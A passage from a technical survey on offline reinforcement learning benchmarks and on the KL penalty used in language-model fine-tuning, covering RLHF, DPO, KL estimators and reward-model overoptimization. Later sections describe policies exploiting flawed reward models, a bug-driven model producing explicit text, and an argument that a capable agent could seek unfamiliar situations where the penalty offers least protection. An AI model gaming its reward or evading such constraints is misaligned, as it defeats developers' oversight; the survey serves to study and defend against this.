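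Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated the expected score of the best policy found by running only a few randomly chosen candidates. If three candidates would score 0, 60 and 90, the expected best score is 50 with one trial, 80 with two and 90 with three. A paper would usually report the 90. The table shows their results for Hopper.

| Expected best return | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | All candidates | Number of candidates |
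|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,832 | 30 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 2,062 | 12 |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 24 | 78 | 30 |

CQL's final return was 30 percent higher than behavior cloning's, but cloning was the better choice for anyone who could run only four policies or fewer. CQL also had ten times as many candidate policies. Cloning was also competitive with CQL and TD3+BC in simulated finance, energy management and industrial control when only a few policies could be run.

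The researchers also compared ways of choosing policies using only the recorded data. Choosing the policies closest to the recorded actions often worked reasonably well, while FQE was sometimes no better than choosing at random. Their measure counts only the best policy found, so it ignores any harm done by the others. They acknowledge that this limits its use in fields such as healthcare.

### A comparison with fixed budgets

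Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each of its settings. Researchers may not change the range from one dataset to the next. The evaluation has four steps:

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range, and record each one's returns over many episodes.
2. Draw 8 of these policies and simulate tuning. Each trial reveals the return of one episode, and a bandit algorithm decides which policy to try next, favoring those with high returns or few trials so far.
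3. After each trial, note the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 500 times and average the results.

This produces a curve of performance against the number of trial episodes. The researchers tested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, six of which were not for locomotion tasks.

No algorithm did well everywhere. ReBRAC had the best score at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside locomotion, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and failed to beat behavior cloning. Their strong early results came almost entirely from locomotion. Implementation may also explain part of the difference, since COMBO averaged 65.9 on the medium-expert locomotion data in the new code, compared with 101.5 in its original paper.

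Additional trials sometimes led to a worse choice. On medium Hopper data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but much higher returns in their best episodes. After a few lucky episodes, such a "distractor" policy can look like the best one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's calculation misses this effect because they assume that one trial reveals a policy's true performance.

The researchers also wrote *Unifloral*, a single program that contains components of many earlier methods, including IQL's expectile values, EDAC's diversity term, cloning penalties and learned environment models. Each component has a setting that turns it on or off, so users can change one without changing the rest of the code. The researchers left out CQL because they judged that its performance did not justify its complexity.

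They created two new methods only by changing these settings. TD3-AWR is ReBRAC with IQL's advantage-weighted cloning as its penalty. Its curve stayed above ReBRAC's on six of the nine datasets and below it on one, and stayed above IQL's on seven. MoBRAC trains ReBRAC on transitions from MOPO's environment model. It outperformed the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on three. However, the idea of combining ReBRAC and IQL in TD3-AWR came from results on the same nine datasets, so new tasks would provide a stronger test.

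Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to eliminate the trials with TOReL, a tuning method that trains an ensemble of environment models and uses the returns they predict to choose the settings of any offline algorithm. They report that it matched or outperformed the bandit procedure without any real episodes. When they used a similar ensemble to predict the returns of their own policies, the average error was less than a quarter of FQE's. They tested these predictions on simulated locomotion, where learned models tend to be accurate, so the method may be less reliable elsewhere.

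### Which methods lead in 2026

The main families of methods are now hard to tell apart on D4RL's locomotion tasks. EDAC, ReBRAC and the best model-based methods all have average scores between about 80 and 85, although not on the same datasets. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) therefore uses only 10,000 transitions per D4RL task to reveal differences between methods.

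Many researchers have moved to a harder benchmark, *OGBench*, in which a simulated humanoid or four-legged robot must navigate large mazes, and a robot arm must move cubes or press buttons to solve a puzzle. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) explains that OGBench originally tested whether a policy could reach any given goal. Versions with one fixed task and a reward make it suitable for ordinary offline methods.

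In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) compared nine methods on 50 OGBench tasks and part of D4RL. Their method still combines an actor-critic with a cloning penalty, but its policy is a *normalizing flow*, a network that can represent separate groups of good actions and calculate the exact probability of each action. It also has four larger critics and chooses among 32 sampled actions when the policy runs. The "generative" column shows the best of five other methods with similarly flexible policies.

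| Average score | Behavior cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | Best generative | ReBRAC-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant AntMaze | 0.2 | 4.0 | 26.2 | 61.2 | 75.0 |
| Large humanoid maze | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| Two cubes | 1.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 40.1 | 8.3 |
| Larger button puzzle | 0.2 | 7.4 | 14.0 | 30.5 | 52.2 |
| All 50 OGBench tasks | 2.8 | 23.4 | 31.0 | 52.3 | 74.8 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 17.2 | 57.2 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
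| D4RL robot hand | 16.1 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 21.9 | 33.6 |

Behavior regularization with a flexible policy performs best on most of these tasks. The researchers cannot explain why ReBRAC-v2 does so badly with two cubes. The comparison leaves out model-based methods, CQL, and EDAC, so it does not show how they would rank on OGBench.

ReBRAC-v2 also depended on extensive tuning in the simulator. The researchers tried about 600 configurations on six tasks, then tested 16 combinations of two penalty strengths in each environment. On the 40 tasks not used in this selection, it scored 74.1 and the best competitor scored 54.2, so tuning on the test tasks explains little of its lead. But with four training runs for each combination, even the final step required running 64 policies per environment, which no hospital could do.

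The penalty still matters a lot. Removing one part of it reduced the average score on the six development tasks from 63.7 to 7.4, and retuning the remaining part raised the score only to 18.7.

### Long tasks and more data

A lack of data does not explain all the failures on OGBench. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested standard methods on four robotics tasks that are among the benchmark's hardest, and they fell short even with a billion transitions. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, helped on some tasks but was not enough to master them.

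The researchers traced part of the problem to the number of backups, using a simulated combination lock. The lock has up to 4,096 states in a row, each with one correct action, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. With ordinary one-step targets, information about the goal must pass through as many as 4,096 backups. A 64-step target adds up 64 recorded rewards before using a value estimate, which reduces the maximum to 64 backups. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal.

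Multi-step targets also improved results on many of the robot tasks without any change to the network. They did not help enough with eight cubes, where the policy had to be simpler. The paper's method, SHARSA, uses a cloned high-level policy to propose several states to reach a number of steps later, then picks the one with the highest value under a SARSA value function. A cloned low-level policy then chooses the actions to get there.

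SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Multi-step targets include the rewards from whatever the behavior policy did during those steps, so they work best if the recorded actions are already close to optimal over short stretches.

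## The Kullback–Leibler penalty in language model fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a language model can sample from it as often as they like, but they do not have the true reward, because a person would have to judge every response. They therefore optimize a learned estimate of human judgment and commonly use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its initial version.

### The fine-tuning objective

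A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, so it is a policy. The state can be the prompt and the action the whole response, or the state can be the prompt plus the text written so far and the action the next token. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model r(x, y), which predicts how much people would like response y to prompt x. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher.

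In the last step, the policy π maximizes

average of r(x, y) over π's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. This is the objective of behavior regularization, with the reward model in place of the Q-function and the reference model in place of the behavior policy. It has the same exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

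### From dialogue records to human preferences

The penalty came to language models partly through offline reinforcement learning. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The rewards included signs that the person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long conversations and laughter.

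Each action was one of 20,000 words, and most of them were missing from the data in any given context, so maximization bias was a serious problem. Jaques and colleagues therefore used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a pretrained language model. They believed they were the first to use such a penalty against overestimation in this setting. They chose the pretrained model because it was a more reliable guide to realistic language than a model fitted to the few exchanges in their data.

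Crowdworkers then talked to the chatbots and rated five qualities on seven-point scales. Ordinary Q-learning had a total score of 11.9 and a discrete-action version of BCQ scored 10.6, while three versions with the KL penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7. One of the rewards was for asking questions, and without the penalty the chatbot asked one at every turn and filled each reply to the maximum length, often with nonsense. The penalty prevented most of this loss in quality, but the penalized chatbots were not rated higher in quality than the pretrained model, although they drew more positive reactions from users.

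*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites this work and an earlier paper by Jaques as the source of its penalty. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts, trained a reward model on the choices, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's story continuations to the original's 86 to 88 percent of the time.

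"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the responses, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers were not asked to judge. It also stops the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward function. This is the same concern as extrapolation error. In a test without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words.

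### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

In the simplest version of this experiment, people compared only texts from the reference model. The reference model was therefore the behavior policy for the reward model's training data, which contained few examples of any kind of text that the reference model rarely wrote. When the compared texts come from other models, the link between what the reference model often writes and what the training data covers is weaker, because a response can be common under the reference model and still be unlike anything people judged.

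Unlike a value function's errors, a reward model's errors do not compound through backups, because the model learns from human judgments and its targets do not include its own estimates.

Many fine-tuning methods have no learned value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, does train a value network, but on the current policy's responses. One exception is the method in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), which learns a Q-function over tokens. It optimized the penalized objective about as well as PPO, and language models acting as judges preferred its output.

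Sampling new responses does not correct the reward model's errors, however. An online agent can correct an overestimated value by trying the action and receiving the true reward. When a language model generates an overrated response, the reward model gives it the same mistaken score, and training makes the response more common.

Only new human judgments can correct the reward model's score. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by collecting comparisons of the current policy's texts and retraining the reward model 19 times during fine-tuning. People preferred the resulting summaries to those produced with a fixed reward model about 65 percent of the time. Retraining made no difference for story continuations, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data. The procedure also made label quality hard to monitor.

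Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that a language model agent can take minutes to finish a task, so the training program receives responses from older copies of the model. The software that generates text may also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with identical weights. Zhang's method penalizes divergence from the copy that produced each response, which is behavior regularization in the original sense.

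*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar penalty in its version of GRPO, which reuses each batch of responses for several updates. Without the penalty, the error rate rose during training on tasks with a single reward at the end. Here the penalty compensates for old data and would be useful even with a perfect reward.

### A rare response with a mistaken score

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.099 and C with probability 0.001. The reward model correctly scores A at 1 and B at 2, but it scores C at 10 when C's true value is 0. The table shows the policy that maximizes the penalized objective.

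| | A | B | C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| β = 5 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| β = 2 | 78.0% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| β = 1 | 9.7% | 2.9% | 87.4% | 8.89 | 0.16 |

Always giving C would incur a penalty of β · ln 1000, or about 6.9β. C's score is 9 points above A's, which is more than the penalty of 6.9 at β = 1 but less than the penalty of 13.8 at β = 2. As in offline learning, the penalty discourages rare choices and rules out only those with zero probability, and a standard language model gives every token some probability.

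A high KL penalty also limits real improvements. At β = 5, the better response B becomes only slightly more common. If the reward model had scored C correctly, β = 1 would have raised B's probability to 23 percent and the average true value to 1.23.

The Kullback–Leibler penalty on a response adds up over all its tokens, so it can be large for a long response. Ziegler and colleagues used coefficients of 0.03 and 0.1 for two summarization tasks, with summaries of up to 75 tokens and scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a policy always writes the same 75-token summary, and the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of one in ten. The divergence is 75 × ln 10, or about 173, so the penalty is 5.2 at the lower coefficient and 17.3 at the higher one. At the lower coefficient, a score that is too high by a little over five standard deviations would be enough to outweigh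 the penalty.

Some harmful responses are not rare enough in the original model's output to incur a large penalty. A bug made Ziegler and colleagues' program reward the opposite of what people preferred, while the penalty still favored natural language. The model learned to respond to any prompt with sexually explicit text, which the labelers had been told to rate very low. The penalty only kept the text from becoming gibberish.

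### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over all possible responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens. Programs therefore estimate the divergence from the responses they sample.

The simplest estimate adds up ln(π/π₀) over the tokens of a response. Suppose the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1. For the second token, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. The two terms are 1.61 and −0.69, so the estimate is 0.92. With β = 0.1, the program would subtract 0.092 from the score.

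For a single token, let u = π₀/π. Three estimates are common:

K1 = −ln u

K2 = ½ · (ln u)²

K3 = u − 1 − ln u

K1 and K3 are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less between samples. K2 is biased, but the bias is small when the two policies are similar.

A program can estimate the divergence accurately and still compute the wrong training step, a mistake that Tang and Munos (2025) found in several widely used programs in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. A change in the policy affects the average penalty by changing the estimate for each token and by changing how often each token occurs. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the second.

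Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, while the policy gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.51, as in the earlier vasopressin example. The last two columns show how fast the penalty appears to grow as the first token becomes more likely; the correct slope is 2.20.

| | First token | Second token | Average | Slope, used in the reward | Slope, used in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
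| K1 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 | 2.20 | 0 |
| K2 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 1.12 | 2.20 |
| K3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

K1 is correct in the reward, but in the loss its gradient averages to zero, so it only adds noise. K2 is correct in the loss even though it overestimates the divergence. K1's negative values are necessary for it to be right on average, and they cause no bias in the reward, but *MDPO* (2025) avoids K1 because those values might reward the policy artificially.

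GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos show that, for a single token, its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which penalizes a policy for giving up common outputs but hardly at all for favoring rare ones. If A, B and C in the earlier example were single tokens, the best policy under the reversed penalty would choose C 78 percent of the time at β = 2 and 44 percent at β = 5, compared with 8 and 0.6 percent under the intended penalty. A developer could therefore choose a coefficient that looks safe and get much weaker protection than expected.

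Including K3 in the reward as a penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the penalty should make the token more likely. But K3 is 6.7 for this token and almost zero for the alternative, so subtracting it from the reward makes the token even less likely.

### How much the errors matter

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss. They fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every coefficient they tried. K1 in the loss was often unstable, and when stable it performed about as well as no penalty, as the zero slope suggests.

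The other two combinations were stable, and K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, its relative advantage was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions for one model, and 16 percent and 4 percent for the other. Weaker penalties generally gave higher accuracy, which makes sense when the reward comes from checking answers, because there is no reward model to exploit.

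When the training data came from older copies of the model, none of the four combinations of estimator (K1 or K3) and placement (in the reward or in the loss) gave a correct gradient for the whole response. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

With fresh samples, a program can correct K3 by using it in both places, since the two slopes in the table, 0.60 and 1.60, add up to 2.20. For a single token, multiplying K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time has the same effect. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) uses a version of this correction and credits it to DeepSeek. Large values can still cause trouble, as in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), where occasional spikes in K3 derailed training while K2 remained stable.

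A correct slope for each token is not enough for a whole response, because each token also influences later tokens. An unusual opening may lead to a passage that the reference model would almost never write. Tang and Munos therefore penalize each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. The value penalty in BRAC similarly carries future penalties back to earlier states.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

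The same coefficient can lead to quite different divergences in different training runs. Ziegler and colleagues therefore sometimes set a target for the divergence and let the program adjust β:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (measured KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 11, β rises by 1 percent. β can change by at most 2 percent per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

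"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a target KL divergence from the reference model of 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. A divergence of 10 nats still leaves the policy a lot of freedom, since it could write nothing but texts from a set that the reference model produces once in 22,000 attempts. A target makes runs easier to compare, but choosing it still requires judging how far the reward model can be trusted.

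### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution of the penalized objective and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Every policy therefore corresponds to a reward function for which it would be optimal. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all responses, but it turns out to be unnecessary. In the standard *Bradley–Terry* model of preferences, the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ(difference in rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

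−ln σ( β · ln( π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · ln( π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

The coefficient β determines how far the policy has to move to fit the data. Suppose nine people in ten prefer the first of two responses. The loss is lowest when the difference in rewards is ln 9, so the ratio of the two probabilities must grow by a factor of 9^(1/β), which is 9 for β = 1, 81 for β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion for β = 0.1. If everyone prefers the same response, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so no positive β limits the ratio and the result depends on when training stops.

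DPO usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which makes it closer to offline reinforcement learning than PPO is. Ideally, the reference model is the one that generated the responses. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to imitate the preferred responses, much as offline methods estimate an unknown behavior policy.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on summarization and dialogue. However, its loss is computed only on the recorded responses. When training lowers the probability of a rejected response, some of that probability can move to responses that nobody has compared. An ordinary KL penalty is computed on samples from the current policy, so it would penalize such a response once it was sampled. DPO draws no new samples during training, and its loss does not directly penalize this shift in probability.

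## How far the penalty prevents exploitation of a reward model

A reward model's score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Detecting this requires measuring the true reward as well as the learned one, and collecting enough human judgments to do so throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized language models against a proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

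### Curves of true against learned reward

The two optimization methods were reinforcement learning with PPO and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the original model of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand samples.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

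best-of-n: d · (g − h · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (g − h · ln d)

where g describes the early gain and h the later decline. With g = 1 and h = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. At a divergence of 16, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

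Larger proxy reward models had a smaller h, so their scores remained useful further into optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence from the original model. When they varied the penalty's coefficient, the gold score followed the same curve against divergence, and penalized runs stopped earlier on that curve. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so the gap between the two scores widened. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

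Stopping early still helps, but a developer has to know when the true reward peaks, and can't tell this from the proxy score. A safe divergence for one method is also a poor guide to what is safe for another, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. A correction for response length changed the tradeoff between divergence and quality, but did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

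### Why the true reward falls

Random error alone would not produce such a decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as that reward, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the score. Selecting for a higher score is then inefficient but does not lower the true reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score answers higher the longer they get, without limit. A Q-function makes the same kind of mistake when it continues an upward trend beyond the recorded actions.

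Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help. If the formula restarts from zero distance each time developers retrain, dividing the same distance d into k equal rounds adds h · d · ln k to the final gold score. For h = 0.25, d = 4 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.4. This calculation assumes that g and h stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues also leaves out errors in human judgments. They advise caution in extrapolating the curves to more capable systems, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

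### How much optimization the data can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a simple selection problem to derive how large a divergence developers' comparisons justify. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is about σ · √(2 ln m) above average when m is large, and always choosing it produces a divergence of at most ln m. A divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ · √(2K).

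The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. If a response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, the gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, a divergence above 7.6 cannot increase the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 9.9.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(ln M). This formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95 to 96 percent when they did. A formula using ln M instead fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted samples from the reference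 model and did not train a policy, which could move much further from that model.

### Rare responses with extreme rewards

A limit on divergence is useful only if a small divergence rules out a large error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small divergence can still allow a large error when the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

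Suppose the reference model produces a response with a mistaken reward of t with probability 1/t², and all other rewards are near zero. Raising that probability to 1/t adds about 1 to the average reward. The divergence is 0.036 for t = 100 and 0.0008 for t = 10,000. By choosing larger values of t, a policy can gain the same reward with almost no divergence. It can also make the average reward arbitrarily large while the divergence approaches zero.

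If the true value of responses has a light tail, it cannot rise much at such a small divergence, so the policy has an excellent score but is little better than the reference model. If the probability of the mistaken reward had been e⁻ᵗ, the same gain in score would have required a divergence of 0.94 at t = 100 and almost exactly 1 at t = 10,000.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. A language model with a limited response length has only finitely many possible responses, so its reward cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The problem would still arise in practice if rewards followed a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide enough range.

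Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normally distributed for 16,000 texts written by a language model. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under the language model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.4 from the language model. These results are reassuring for the two models, although a better search might find worse cases.

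With light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit, but only if the reward model's error is independent of the true value, which it probably isn't. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores every response correctly except those with a true value between −1 and 1. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of those responses. The noise averages zero at every true value, but the very highest scores go almost entirely to these responses, so even the strictest selection cannot push the average true value much above 1.

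Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why fine-tuning with imperfect rewards succeeds.

### Small divergences with large consequences

For an agent that acts over many steps, the penalty's effectiveness also depends on which differences it penalizes. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), cited by Kwa and colleagues, found that penalizing differences between action probabilities can be ineffective and proposed penalizing differences in the states that the policy visits.

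Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 steps and departs from the reference policy only at the first, where it always takes an irreversible action that the reference policy takes 1 percent of the time. The KL divergence between the action probabilities is ln 100, or 4.6, at that step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.0046 per step. But the agent spends the rest of its time in states that the reference policy reaches in only 1 percent of runs, so the divergence between the distributions of visited states is about 4.6, a thousand times the average for actions. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on states would still be vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards.

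Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that the reference model itself can weaken the penalty. A language model trained on human text predicts what people would write. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor spreads its probability over many possibilities, so it may give a probability of 1 in 50 to an action that no trustworthy person would take. A penalty relative to a trustworthy person would be infinite for that action, but relative to the predictor it is only β · ln 50, or about 3.9β. A capable agent could therefore seek out unfamiliar situations, where the penalty offers the least protection.

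### Replacing the KL divergence

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a reward model can be trusted. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's responses. Its average error on the responses of a new policy π can be as large as

ε · √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in the analysis of CQL. If a policy always gives a response that the reference model gives once in a thousand times, a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 could be wrong by 3.2 about that response. As responses become rarer, the KL divergence grows much more slowly than this possible error.

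χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to penalizing the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy can make a response at most roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under π₀, compared with e^(R/β) times for DPO.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. For a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the reference probabilities are as follows:

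| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

About 14 percent of such datasets contain neither rare response, so they don't show which of the two is good. If the reward model then scores the bad one as good, the KL-regularized policy with β = 0.05 gives that response 96 percent of the time. With the same β, the χPO policy gives it about 0.5 percent of the time and almost always gives the safe response. A larger β would help the KL-regularized policy, but even at the best value, its shortfall from the safe response's reward is about ten times that of χPO at 0.05.

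χPO has the same kind of guarantee as pessimistic offline methods, which DPO lacks. With n comparisons, its shortfall relative to any other policy is proportional to √(C/n), where C is a form of that policy's concentrability coefficient. The guarantee requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a sufficiently flexible policy class, and it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Reaching the √(C/n) rate also depends on setting β correctly, and the right setting depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

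Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a summarization task, using a 1-billion-parameter language model. They measured how often each method's summaries beat a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Win rate | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, 1 pass through the data | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| β = 0.05, 4 passes | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| β = 0.005, 1 pass | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| β = 0.005, 4 passes | 51.6% | 0.5% |

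At the usual DPO setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO degrades much less than DPO with weak penalties and long training. This is partly because its penalty is stronger at the same β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But the result is still useful to developers who cannot find the best setting because they cannot measure the true reward.

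### Lowering uncertain rewards

Developers can make the reward pessimistic instead of limiting the policy more strictly. MOPO does this with the rewards in a learned environment model. A common approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of combining them: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

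Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift probability toward the lowest plausible rewards but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst average reward that the opponent can achieve is

−β · ln( average of exp(−r/β) )

where the average runs over the reward models' scores r. As β grows, this approaches the mean score, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

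Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1, so the mean is 1.4.

| | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.6 |

With a weak penalty, the variance rule can give a response a lower reward than any model in the ensemble did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default, because ensembles usually have only three to ten members, too few to estimate the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71 percent with five members.

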